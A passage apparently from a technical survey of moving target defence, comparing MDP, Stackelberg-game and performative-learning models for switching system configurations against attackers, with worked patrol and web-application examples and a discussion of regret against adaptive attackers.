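They then solved the model for a range of defence costs. In the exploited state, the best action is to defend if this costs no more than 27.5% of the total reward, and to reset if it costs 30% or more. In the normal state, the defender should stop defending and wait once the cost reaches 35%. The model's weak point is its assumption of a fixed 20% chance that someone targets a normal network while its defender waits. An attacker who noticed that the defences were down might target the network more often, and the advice to wait would then be based on too low a figure.

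In the four-configuration web application, the attacker cannot affect the transitions, because the defender alone chooses the next configuration. Bose and colleagues therefore represent the attacker in the rewards, by subtracting the expected attack loss from the reward for each switch. To calculate this loss, they multiply the probability of meeting each attacker type by its chance of success and the damage it does, then add the results. An error about the attacker then distorts the forecast loss for a period but not the forecast of the system's next state. In Zheng and Siami Namin's model, such an error distorts both forecasts.

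Eldosouky, Saad and Niyato (2016), in *Single Controller Stochastic Games for Optimized Moving Target Defense*, study a game with the same structure. The base station of a wireless network keeps changing its encryption method and key while an eavesdropper tries every possible key. Only the base station's choices move the game to a new state. Eldosouky and colleagues keep the eavesdropper as a player, with its own rewards and power costs, and look for a Nash equilibrium. Their method lists every plan that assigns one action to each state. With two encryption methods and two keys for each, the defender has 4⁴ = 256 plans and the eavesdropper 2⁴ = 16. A defender who knew how often the eavesdropper attacked each method could instead solve an MDP with four states and four actions.

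It is also possible to keep the attacker's best response inside the MDP as a constraint. Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, do this in a semi-Markov decision process, an MDP in which the time between decisions can vary. From configuration $i$, the defender chooses the probability $p_{ij}$ of moving to each configuration $j$ and the length $\tau_i$ of the next period. Attack $a$ takes a random time $\xi_{a,j}$ to break into configuration $j$, so a ten-hour period and a four-hour attack leave the attacker six hours of benefit. If $C_{a,j}$ is the defender's loss per hour, $G_{a,j}$ the attacker's gain per hour and $m_{ij}$ the switching cost, the defender's expected cost for the period is

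$$\sum_j p_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau_i-\xi_{a^*,j})^+\big]\,C_{a^*,j}+\sum_j p_{ij}\,m_{ij},$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and the attacker picks

$$a^*\in\arg\max_a\sum_j p_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau_i-\xi_{a,j})^+\big]\,G_{a,j}.$$

With several attacker types, the defender averages the attack loss over a prior. The objective is the lowest long-run cost per unit of time.

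The attacker in this model reacts to the defender's probabilities, so the model avoids the failure described above. But the defender has to supply the prior and $G$, the attacker's payoffs for every type, attack and configuration. A model can therefore have the form of a decision process and still need all the inputs of a Stackelberg game. This model is also harder to solve than an ordinary MDP, because each round of value iteration has to solve the attacker's problem inside the defender's.

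The defender can make each move depend on the current configuration. Li and colleagues show that the 2017 game of Sengupta and colleagues is a special case of theirs, with periods of equal length, instant attacks and the same switching probabilities from every configuration. Using the same probabilities everywhere is optimal only if the switching cost depends on the destination alone. In the web application, the cost also depends on the starting configuration: moving to Python with PostgreSQL costs 100 from PHP with MySQL and 20 from PHP with PostgreSQL.

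### When the defender's action is a set of probabilities

In *Robust Moving Target Defense against Unknown Attacks*, Li and Zheng (2023) turn a whole Stackelberg game into a single-agent MDP. In their game, the attacker picks a configuration to attack, and the attack fails if the system is running a different one. Otherwise it succeeds with probability $\mu_j$ and costs the defender $l_j$. They assume the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses from the attack.

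Their method is to redefine the defender's action. An action is no longer a configuration but a list of probabilities $x_s(j)$ of moving from the current configuration $s$ to each configuration $j$. The attacker knows these probabilities but not the draw. Because the attacker cannot influence where the system goes next, it has no reason to look beyond the current period, and it attacks the configuration with the largest $x_s(j)\mu_j l_j$. The defender can therefore calculate the attacker's response to any action, and the expected reward is

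$$r(s,x_s)=-\max_j x_s(j)\,\mu_j\,l_j-\sum_j x_s(j)\,m_{sj}.$$

This depends only on the state and the defender's action, so the result is an ordinary MDP except that it has infinitely many actions. Solving it gives an SSE of the original game.

The reduction needs two conditions. First, if the attacker has several best responses, they must be equally good for the defender. This follows from the zero-sum assumption about attack losses, because responses that give the attacker equal gains cause the defender equal losses. Second, the attacker's response in one state must not depend on the defender's probabilities in other states. This holds because the attacker cannot influence the state. It would fail in Vorobeychik and Singh's counterexample, where the defender deters an attack in one state by threatening a penalty in the next. In *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic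 Games*, Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) likewise find that Bellman-type methods reach the equilibrium in some classes of games but not all. One class they study has followers who look only one period ahead.

The zero-sum assumption also guarantees that if an attacker with the same abilities does not best-respond, the defender loses no more than in the SSE, because the attacker can't gain more by deviating and the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. Without the assumption, this guarantee does not hold. In the patrol example, the defender loses 1 in the SSE but 7.5 if the attacker makes the mistake of hitting target 1.

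Li and Zheng's reduction assumes the attacker's payoffs, so the defender does not need to know them. But where the assumption is wrong, the defender can lose more than it would if it knew the actual payoffs. Applied to the patrol, the reduction would assume that the attacker gains 10 from target 1 and 4 from target 2. The defender would then choose the maximin strategy and lose 2.86 instead of 1.

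The defender still has to know the attacker's abilities, $\mu$ and $l$. Li and Zheng tested a web application with four configurations, two of which had a protected database. They trained a defence against a "mainstream hacker" and then exposed it to a database specialist. The defence did badly, although it only had to stay in a protected configuration, where the specialist could do nothing. They therefore propose training on a large pool of simulated attackers and adjusting the policy once the real one appears. After 100 periods of adjustment, this defence came close to the optimum against the mainstream hacker and greatly reduced the losses to the specialist.

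### Why an MDP's solution contains no randomness

Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it prescribes a single action in each state. The reason is visible in the Bellman equation. Let $Q(s,d)$ be the expression in its square brackets, the total value of action $d$ in state $s$. A defender who randomises gets a weighted average of these values, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them:

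$$\sum_d x(d)\,Q(s,d)\ \le\ \max_d Q(s,d).$$

The optimal policy in Li and Zheng's MDP also prescribes one action per state, although that action is a set of probabilities.

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that games differ from MDPs in this respect, because a player of rock, paper, scissors who always makes the same choice loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. Littman tested the difference on a simple soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. One program used Q-learning, which estimates $Q(s,d)$ from experience and treats the opponent as part of the environment. Another used minimax-Q, which plans for the opponent's most damaging reply and can randomise. Both trained for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random.

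The Q-learner won 99.4% of its games against that opponent and finished them much faster than the minimax-Q player. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learner won none of its 5,500 games against its challenger, because every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q player won 35% of its games against its challenger. In theory it should have won half, but it had not finished learning.

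Littman's challengers are like an attacker who can study a patrol before striking. In the patrol example, if the guard is always at target 1, the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender loses 4. If the guard is always at target 2, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender loses 10. The best deterministic policy therefore loses 4, compared with 1 in the SSE and 2.86 under the maximin strategy. A published rota that changed from night to night would do no better, since the attacker could always go where the guard wasn't. Randomising would help this defender even without knowledge of the attacker's payoffs, but it never has an advantage over the best deterministic policy in an MDP built on fixed attack probabilities.

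Solving the MDP again whenever the attacks change can leave the defender worse off than ignoring the data. Suppose the guard starts at target 1 and the attacks fall on target 2. The defender moves the guard to target 2, the attacker switches to target 1, and the defender moves the guard back. The loss alternates between 4 and 10 and averages 7, which is more than the defender would lose by leaving the guard at target 1.

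If the defender uses the full record of attacks rather than only the latest, the cycle becomes milder but continues. The defender then guards target 1 whenever more than two-sevenths of all past attacks have hit it. Whichever target the defender guards, the attacker hits the other, which pushes the share back towards two-sevenths. In the long run, the defender guards target 2 on two nights out of seven, and the average loss is 5.71.

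### Stable policies and optimal policies

The re-optimising defender keeps choosing the best policy for the attacks that have just happened, but the new policy's success depends on the attacks that it will bring about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this distinction for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, if a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to MDPs whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use.

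Let $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in the environment that policy $\pi'$ brings about. A performatively stable policy $\pi_S$ and a performatively optimal policy $\pi_O$ satisfy

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\pi_S},\qquad \pi_O\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\pi}.$$

A stable policy is the best one for the environment it creates, so a defender who solved the MDP again would have no reason to change it. An optimal policy gives the best result after the environment has reacted to it, even if some other policy would look better in that environment.

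Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. If the policy plays action A with probability $\theta$, the reward is $1/2-\epsilon\theta$ for A and $1/2+\epsilon\theta$ for B, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Always playing B is stable and earns 1/2 per period. As with the patrol, the optimal policy is random and unstable. It plays A a quarter of the time and earns $1/2+\epsilon/8$ on average, but B then has a higher reward than A. A learner who took those rewards as fixed would drop A, and B's reward would then fall to 1/2.

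In the patrol example, the SSE is the optimal policy. Perdomo and colleagues likewise note that when a bank publishes a rule for granting loans and applicants adjust their applications to it, the bank's Stackelberg strategy is the performative optimum. The SSE patrol isn't stable, because all the attacks fall on target 2 while the guard spends a quarter of the time at target 1. No other patrol is stable either if the attacker always breaks ties in the defender's favour. But if the attacker broke the tie by hitting target 1 in two attacks out of seven, the defender would have no reason to move the guard, and the result would be the Nash equilibrium, with a loss of 2.86.

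Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the task is to predict a number that is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. They prove that retraining settles on a stable point if the environment changes gradually enough as the prediction changes and the loss function curves upwards enough. The best-responding attacker breaks the first condition by jumping from one target to the other at $p=1/4$.

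An attacker who responded smoothly to the patrol would not solve the problem, because the patrol also breaks the second condition. For any given mix of attacks, the defender's loss is linear in $p$, so the best reply is nearly always $p=0$ or $p=1$. Suppose the attacker hits target 1 with probability $(1-p)/2$. The patrol is stable at $p=3/7$, where the defender loses 2.86, and optimal at $p=4/7$, where the defender loses 2.71. A defender who keeps re-optimising reaches neither and alternates between losses of 4 and 5.

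Mandal and colleagues restore convergence by adding a penalty that curves the objective and discourages extreme policies. With four states, a discount factor of 0.9 and an attacker who affects only the rewards, their guarantee requires the weight on the penalty to exceed 1.92 million times the sensitivity of the rewards to the defender's behaviour. Convergence may well occur under milder conditions, but the theorem covers only attackers who hardly react or penalties that far outweigh the rewards.

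The stable solutions that these methods converge to can also be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, report that all earlier methods for MDPs aimed only at stable policies. Their method tries small changes to the policy and measures how the results change after the environment has reacted, and they prove that it reaches the optimal policy in a reasonable time. It needs no model of the attacker's goals, but it assumes that the environment changes smoothly with the policy, which rules out an attacker who switches targets at a threshold.

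### The case for treating the attacker as fixed

Not every attacker studies the defence. Suppose an attacker hits target 1 every night out of habit. The MDP's solution is to keep the guard there, and the defender loses nothing. The SSE strategy loses 7.5. The table gives the average loss for four patrols against this attacker, one with the opposite habit, and the observant attacker of the Stackelberg game:

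| Patrol | Observant attacker | Always hits target 1 | Always hits target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at target 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Always at target 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| SSE (target 1 with probability 1/4) | 1 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Maximin (target 1 with probability 5/7) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, argue for the single-agent model. They say that equilibrium policies are conservative and do not necessarily exploit an opponent's weaknesses, and that games with hidden information are too hard to solve at realistic sizes. If the attacker's policy is fixed, and the defender knows it or can estimate it from data, the game becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP) whose transition probabilities account for the attacker's actions. Planning programs can handle very large POMDPs. For example, POMCP has solved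 problems with up to 10⁵⁶ states using a few seconds of computation.

The test case is a network of four machines, two of which are targets. The defender earns 10 points for every step in which both targets are safe and loses 800 if the attacker compromises one. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting a single machine and 50 for resetting all four. Sensors report which machines the attacker controls, but the reports are sometimes wrong. Even for a network this small, writing out the best policy takes a diagram with more than 100,000 nodes in some versions, because the defender has to weigh how many false alarms in a row might be hiding a real intrusion. A game model would have to handle all of this and the attacker's reasoning as well.

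Booker and Musman add that a defender can still get a cautious policy from a POMDP by assuming that the attacker always does the most damage. The single-agent model requires some assumption about attackers' behaviour, but not that they are naive. The table shows how much a defender can lose when the assumption is wrong. A defender who wrongly assumes that the attacker habitually hits target 1 loses 4 to the observant attacker, 3 more than necessary. One who wrongly assumes a habit of hitting target 2 loses 9 more than necessary.

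Past attacks may not reveal which assumption is right. While the defender follows the SSE strategy, the observant attacker and the habitual attacker both hit target 2 every time, so their records are identical. To tell them apart, the defender has to change the patrol. If the guard's share of nights at target 1 falls from 25% to 20% and the attacker notices, the loss drops to 0.8 against the habitual attacker and rises to 8 against the observant one.

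## Planning from estimated attacks without attacker payoffs

A defender who treats attackers as part of the environment still needs attack probabilities. Bose and colleagues estimate them from successful attacks. Their defender counts break-ins by each type of attacker, turns the counts into probabilities, and uses them to solve the MDP. It then updates the counts, probabilities and solution as new attacks arrive.

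### The model

In the web application's MDP, the states are configurations, the actions are switches and the transitions are deterministic, so the defender's only uncertainty is about the reward, which depends on who attacks. If the defender chooses action $d$ in configuration $s$ and the site moves to $s'$, the expected reward is

$$R(s,d)=M-L(s,d)-\alpha\,m(s,d).$$

Here $m$ is the switching cost and $\alpha$ is the weight the defender gives it. The calculations below use $\alpha=1$. The constant $M$, which Bose and colleagues set to 200, is the reward for a period with no switch and no successful attack. It raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

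Other models penalize switching differently. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the defender plans over repeated episodes and incurs a penalty proportional to how much its policy changes from one episode to the next. In the web application, by contrast, a defender whose policy is to move the site every period incurs a penalty every period, even if the policy never changes.

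The remaining term, $L$, is the expected attack loss:

$$L(s,d)=\sum_\tau \hat P(\tau\mid s,d)\,\mu(\tau,s')\,l(\tau,s').$$

The sum runs over attacker types $\tau$. $\hat P$ is the estimated probability that the attacker is of that type, $\mu$ is the type's success rate against the new configuration, and $l$ is the defender's loss if the attack succeeds. As in Li and Zheng's model, a type consists only of success rates and losses, and doesn't include what the attacker wants.

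The table gives the success rate and then the loss for each type:

| | PHP, MySQL | Python, MySQL | PHP, PostgreSQL | Python, PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream hacker | 0.32, 61 | 0.32, 43 | 0.36, 66 | 0.36, 29 |
| Database hacker | 0.70, 43 | 0.70, 43 | 0.65, 50 | 0.65, 50 |
| Unknown | 0.78, 100 | 0.70, 100 | 0.87, 100 | 0, 0 |

The last row holds the unknown type's true values, which the simulator uses but the defender does not have. *Factored MDP based Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling* (Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar, 2024), a shorter version of the same work, defines the unknown type as a catch-all for every kind of attacker the defender doesn't know about.

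The other numbers come from the same kind of expert ratings as in the 2017 game, except that the ease of exploiting a flaw now sets the attacker's chance of success instead of counting towards the attacker's reward.

### The algorithm

In each period, the defender goes through five steps:

1. Rebuild the MDP with the latest estimates and solve it. A real defender might do this only after unusual activity, but in the simulations it happens every period.
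2. Make the switch that the policy prescribes, or stay put.
3. Observe whether an attack succeeded and, if so, which type of attacker was responsible.
4. Shrink all the old counts and add 1 to the count for that type and that switch.
5. Turn the counts into new probabilities.

The fourth step uses a discount parameter $\beta$, which is 2 in the simulations. It is separate from the discount factor $\gamma$ in the MDP. If $n_{\tau,s,d}$ is the count of successes by type $\tau$ after switch $(s,d)$, the update is

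$$n_{\tau,s,d}\leftarrow\frac{n_{\tau,s,d}}{\beta}+\begin{cases}1&\text{if type }\tau\text{ has just succeeded after switch }(s,d),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The fifth step divides each count by the type's success rate and then scales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat P(\tau\mid s,d)=\frac{n_{\tau,s,d}/\mu(\tau,s')}{\sum_{\tau'}n_{\tau',s,d}/\mu(\tau',s')}.$$

The division corrects for failed attacks, which the defender doesn't count. An attacker who succeeds a third of the time makes about three attempts for every success. If a type's success rate in a configuration is zero, its probability there is set to zero too.

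Suppose the site stays on PHP with MySQL for two periods and all the counts start at zero. In the first period a mainstream hacker breaks in, so that type's count becomes 1. In the second period an unknown attacker breaks in, so the mainstream hacker's count falls to 0.5 and the unknown type's count becomes 1.

The mainstream hacker's success rate is 0.32. The defender has no success rate for the unknown type, so Bose and colleagues assume a rate of 1. Dividing by these rates gives 0.5/0.32 = 1.56 for the mainstream hacker and 1/1 = 1 for the unknown type. Dividing each result by their total, 2.56, gives estimated probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39. The mainstream hacker's probability is higher, even though its success is older, because one success at a rate of 0.32 implies about three attempts.

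### How the estimates behave

With $\beta=2$, a success counts for half as much after one period, a quarter after two and less than a thousandth after ten, so the defender can react quickly. Suppose mainstream hackers have succeeded in every period for a long time, and then unknown attackers succeed in every period instead. The estimated probability of an unknown attacker rises from 0 to 24% after one success, 49% after two, 69% after three and 83% after four.

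The estimates can also change sharply, because they rest on the equivalent of about three observations even with a success every period. After a long run of successes by unknown attackers, a single success by a mainstream hacker raises the estimate for that type from 0 to 76%. A $\beta$ closer to 1 would make the estimates steadier but slower to reflect a real change.

The assumed success rate of 1 makes unknown attackers look rarer than they are. Their true rate against PHP with MySQL is 0.78, which would change the estimates in the example to 0.55 and 0.45. But the defender also assumes that every attack by an unknown attacker succeeds when forecasting losses, and this raises the forecast by more than the low estimate of their frequency reduces it. If the defender knows that such an attack causes a loss of 100, the forecast loss is about 51 per period with the assumed rate and 46 with the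 true one. The assumption is therefore cautious, provided the loss figure is right. The algorithm needs this figure, but the paper gives no rule for choosing it. A defender could use the average damage from past break-ins by unknown attackers.

The scaling in the fifth step makes the probabilities add up to 1 for every switch, as if exactly one attack arrived in every period. That is true in the simulations, but a real site may have periods without attacks. Such a period shrinks all the counts by the same factor, so the scaled estimates don't change. If a database hacker breaks into PHP with MySQL once and no attacks follow for 500 periods, the forecast loss is still 0.7 × 43 = 30.1 per period, the same as if a database hacker had attacked every time.

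Bose and colleagues show that, while the mix of attackers stays the same, each type's count divided by its success rate is, on average, proportional to that type's true probability. This is enough to compare two attacker types in one configuration. But a plan has to compare configurations, so the defender also needs to know how many attacks succeed in each one.

The patrol example shows how much the difference can add to the defender's losses. Suppose 90% of attacks hit target 2 and 10% hit target 1, whatever the guard does. If the guard is always at target 2, the defender loses 10 one night in ten, an average of 1 per night, compared with an average of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 per night if the guard is always at target 1.

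Suppose the defender uses the estimator and treats the attackers of each target as a type. When the guard is at target 2, only attacks on target 1 succeed. After scaling, these make up 100% of the estimated attacks, so the forecast loss is 10 instead of the true 1. When the guard is at target 1, the forecast is 4 instead of the true 3.6. After a few break-ins at each target, the defender settles on guarding target 1 and loses 3.6 a night, more than three times the loss from guarding target 2.

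The defender could fix this by dividing by the number of periods in which it made the switch, discounted in the same way as the successes, and letting the probabilities add up to less than 1. The success rates would then cancel out of the expected loss, because the defender divides by $\mu$ when estimating the probabilities and multiplies by it when calculating $L$. The forecast would be a weighted average of past losses after that switch, which the defender could compute without knowing success rates or types.

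Attacker types could still help the defender apply what it learns in one configuration to another. If a mainstream hacker breaks into PHP with MySQL, the defender has reason to expect mainstream hackers on PHP with PostgreSQL too. The published algorithm doesn't make this inference, because it keeps a separate count for each combination of type and switch, 48 in all for the web application. If no attack has ever succeeded after a particular switch, the formula divides zero by zero, and the paper doesn't give a starting value. A starting value of zero would make every untried switch look free of attacks, which would at least encourage the defender to try it.

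### What the defender still has to know

The method removes the attacker's payoffs from the model, but it keeps a good deal of other knowledge about attackers. The defender needs:

- the success rate of every known type in every configuration,
- the loss from a successful attack by every known type in every configuration,
- the cost of every switch,
- prompt and reliable news of whether an attack has succeeded,
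- a way to recognise the attacker's type after a success, or to recognise that it is none of the known types.

The last two assumptions are demanding. Li and Zheng's model likewise assumes that the defender discovers and repairs any compromise at the end of the period, so the next period starts with no compromise. Many real intruders try to stay hidden for much longer. Bose and colleagues suggest software that learns the normal behaviour of users and devices and flags departures from it, which can detect a breach and help gauge the damage.

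Identifying the attacker's type is harder. On Python with MySQL, mainstream hackers and database hackers can both exploit MySQL, and a successful attack by either causes a loss of 43. The defender therefore can't infer the type from the damage, but the forecast depends heavily on which type the defender assumes. The expected loss per period is 0.32 × 43 = 13.8 if the defender attributes the only break-in so far to a mainstream hacker, and 0.7 × 43 = 30.1 if the defender attributes it to a database hacker.

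The success rates and losses also stay fixed while the algorithm runs. The defender records the damage from each attack but uses only the attacker's type in the estimates. If a mainstream hacker acquired a much more destructive tool, the MDP would still use the old loss figure until somebody changed it by hand or reclassified the attacker as unknown.

A Stackelberg defender needs most of this information too, because the defender's own payoffs depend on how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. The defender also needs to know the attacker's payoffs but doesn't have to identify attackers after an attack. The method of Bose and colleagues therefore suits a defender who has good monitoring but little insight into motives. It would be of little use to a defender who can't reliably detect attackers, even one who understands them well.

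### Planning a move

Suppose now that 10% of attackers are mainstream hackers and 90% are unknown, with no database hackers, and that this mix is the same in every configuration. Assume also that the defender has learned the true success rates and losses of the unknown type. On PHP with MySQL, the expected attack loss per period is

$$0.1\times0.32\times61+0.9\times0.78\times100\approx72.$$

The table shows the same calculation for all four configurations, for a site that is running PHP with MySQL at the start. The last column is the total discounted cost, at a discount factor of 0.9, of going straight to a configuration and staying there:

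| Next configuration | Attack loss per period | Switching cost | Cost this period | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, MySQL (stay) | 72.2 | 0 | 72.2 | 722 |
| Python, MySQL | 64.4 | 20 | 84.4 | 664 |
| PHP, PostgreSQL | 80.7 | 60 | 140.7 | 867 |
| Python, PostgreSQL | 1.0 | 100 | 101.0 | 110 |

A defender who plans one period at a time stays on PHP with MySQL, because 72 is the lowest cost this period. The same comparison recurs every period, so this defender never leaves and incurs a total cost of 722. The MDP's solution is to move to Python with PostgreSQL at once, for a total of 110. The move costs 100 but saves 71 in every period, so the savings exceed the cost of moving by the second period. Even a fairly impatient defender, with a discount factor of 0.3, would leave PHP with MySQL.

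The detour through Python with MySQL is not worthwhile here, because it saves 35 in discounted switching costs but exposes the site for one period to a loss of 64 instead of 1. It becomes the better route with the mix of attackers that Bose and colleagues use to start their simulations: 50% mainstream hackers, 35% database hackers and 15% unknown attackers. The expected loss per period is then 28 on Python with MySQL, only 11 more than the 17 on Python with PostgreSQL. The total cost is 242 for the detour, 266 for the direct switch and 320 for staying. A defender who considered only the current period would again stay.

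These calculations use the true mix of attackers. Estimates based on break-ins would be less accurate, but with 90% unknown attackers they would lead to the same move. If the counts matched their long-run averages, the forecast loss on PHP with MySQL would be 90 instead of 72, because the success rate is assumed to be 1. On Python with PostgreSQL it would be 10.4 instead of 1, because unknown attackers never succeed there and the scaling attributes every attack to mainstream hackers. The estimated total loss would then be 900 for staying and 204 for moving.

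### When the moving target stops moving

With 90% unknown attackers, the best policy from every configuration is to switch to Python with PostgreSQL and stay there. The moving target defence then becomes static, as long as the estimates don't change much.

According to *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), an attacker progresses steadily towards compromising a static system, and changing the system's configuration disrupts that progress. Li and Zheng want the defender to randomise its moves, but an MDP like this one can always be solved without randomising.

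The model treats staying in one configuration as harmless because it assumes an attacker is as likely to succeed on the first day as on the hundredth. The defender could correct this by adding the time since the last switch to the state and making the success rates rise with it. The MDP would then weigh the switching cost against the growing risk of staying. But the defender would need to know how quickly attackers learn, and a catalogue of published flaws does not include that information.

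Anyone who watched the site settle could predict its configuration from then on, so a database hacker could prepare an attack on PostgreSQL in advance. If database hackers replaced all the other attackers, the expected loss would rise from 1 to 32.5 per period. According to the MDP, the defender would still do best to stay with PostgreSQL, since moving to MySQL would save only 2.4 per period and cost at least 50.

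An observer could also learn from the configurations the defender avoids. Bose and colleagues ran a simulation in which the only attacker was a database hacker who could break into PostgreSQL but not MySQL. The defender switched databases only from PostgreSQL to MySQL, but switched languages equally in both directions. They point out that the defender's own staff could infer a flaw in PostgreSQL from this pattern and investigate. An outsider who saw the same switches could also infer the flaw, and might try to exploit it on other sites that still ran PostgreSQL.

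### Larger systems

With four configurations, a computer can list every switch and solve the MDP exactly. A site with ten components, each available in two versions, would have 1,024 configurations and about a million possible switches. Each added component doubles the number of configurations and quadruples the number of switches.

Bose and colleagues deal with this by using a factored MDP, which describes each state by its components instead of giving it a separate label. The state of the web application is a language and a database, and an action is a choice of each. They record the dependencies in a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which from one period to the next. For example, the next language depends only on the language the defender chooses, while the success of an attack depends on the whole new configuration.

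The description becomes much shorter if the reward is also a sum of terms that each involve only a few components. The web application does not quite fit this pattern. Changing the language costs 20 and changing the database costs 50 or 60, but changing both costs 90 or 100, which is more than the sum of the separate costs. The reward must therefore include a term that depends on both components, and because the application has only two, that term is as large as the original table.

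To solve the MDP, Bose and colleagues use linear programming. The exact version has one unknown, $v_s$, for the value of each configuration:

$$\min_v\ \sum_s\theta_s v_s\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_s\ \ge\ R(s,d)+\gamma v_{s'}\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } d,$$

where the weights $\theta_s$ are positive. The constraints prevent the value of a configuration from falling below what the defender could get by making any single switch. Minimising pushes the values down until they satisfy the Bellman equation. The web application has four unknowns and 16 constraints.

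The approximate version replaces the separate values with a weighted sum of simple functions,

$$v_s\approx\sum_i w_i\,h_i(s),$$

where each $h_i$ depends on only a few components. One function might equal 1 if the site runs Python and 0 otherwise. With one such function per component and a constant, the ten-component site would need 11 weights instead of 1,024 values.

This reduces the number of unknowns, but every switch still has a constraint. In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011) found a way to shrink the set of constraints without changing the solution. All the constraints for one action hold if the strictest one holds, so we only need to find the maximum over all states. We can do this one component at a time, setting aside any term that doesn't involve the current component. In an example with four yes-or-no components, this takes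 23 arithmetic operations instead of 63.

Their main test problem is a ring of computers in which a failed machine can bring down its neighbour. For $n$ machines, the number of constraints grows in proportion to $n^2$ with their method and to $n2^n$ without it. But because of its overheads, the method produces 204 constraints and 149 unknowns for a ring of four machines, compared with 80 and 5 in the plain approximate program. The web application is even smaller, so factoring saves nothing there. Any benefit to the defender would come in larger systems.

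Bose and colleagues take their program from online advertising. In *Logistic Markov Decision Processes*, Mladenov, Boutilier and colleagues plan a sequence of adverts for a user who may or may not click on each one. They start with a few of the constraints, solve the program, find the constraint that the solution violates most, add it and repeat. This method handled problems with up to $2^{54}$ states and $2^{39}$ actions. In the security version, a successful attack replaces a click, and the estimates of attacker types replace the statistical prediction of clicks.

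Unlike a click, which can change what the user does next, an attack on the web application does not change the next configuration. A single ordinary constraint containing the expected attack loss therefore covers both successful and failed attacks.

The approximation can make the policy worse. Guestrin and colleagues warn that, in general, a policy derived from this kind of program has no guarantee of quality. The true values may lack a simple structure even when the costs and transitions have one.

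The web application is small enough to check the approximate program's results. With 90% unknown attackers and equal weights on all four configurations, the program uses a constant, one function for the language and one for the database. It gives the correct discounted cost for three of the configurations. For PHP with MySQL it gives 80 instead of 110, because the cost of that configuration is not the sum of a cost for PHP and a cost for MySQL. The policy is still correct, and the defender moves to Python with PostgreSQL immediately.

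The margin is smaller for the mix with 15% unknown attackers. Under the exact values, switching away from PHP with MySQL immediately is better than waiting one period by 7.8. The approximation reduces that advantage to 2.1, so a slightly larger error would have kept the defender on PHP with MySQL.

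## Limits on what a defender can guarantee when the attacker adapts

A defender who learns about attacks from experience will make mistakes that a better-informed defender would have avoided. Regret measures the effect of these mistakes as the defender's total loss minus that of a benchmark, usually the best single configuration chosen with hindsight. The defender's average loss per period approaches the benchmark's if regret grows more slowly than the number of periods $T$, but stays higher if regret grows in proportion to $T$.

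### External regret and policy regret

Let $\ell_t(d_1,\dots,d_t)$ be the defender's loss in period $t$ after running configurations $d_1$ to $d_t$. The function includes the attacker's reactions, so the loss from today's configuration can depend on what the site ran last month. If $D_1,\dots,D_T$ are the defender's actual choices, which may be random, external regret is

$$\max_d\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(D_1,\dots,D_t)-\ell_t(D_1,\dots,D_{t-1},d)\Big],$$

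and policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(D_1,\dots,D_t)\Big]-\min_d\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(d,\dots,d).$$

The benchmark for policy regret is a site that runs $d$ from the start, with an attacker who reacts to $d$. The benchmark for external regret is harder to interpret. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that this benchmark describes an impossible situation in which the attacker reacts to the defender's original choices while the defender secretly plays something else. The two measures agree if the attacker is oblivious, meaning that past defences have no effect on the attacks.

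Suppose a site can run on MySQL or PostgreSQL and can switch for free. The attacker takes PostgreSQL as a sign of valuable data, and attacks heavily if the site ran it in more than half of the last ten periods. Otherwise the attack is light. The defender's losses are:

| | Light attack | Heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 3 | 9 |
| PostgreSQL | 2 | 8 |

PostgreSQL is better by 1 against either attack, but running it all the time brings on the heavy attacks. Once the attacker has had ten periods to watch, the averages per period are:

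| Defence | Loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always MySQL | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always PostgreSQL | 8 | 0 | 5 |

External regret ranks the two defences in the wrong order. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a player with no policy regret must also have no external regret, and in this example the two goals conflict. Each period spent running MySQL adds 1 to external regret, so a defender can keep external regret low only by running PostgreSQL almost all the time, which makes policy regret grow by about 5 per period.

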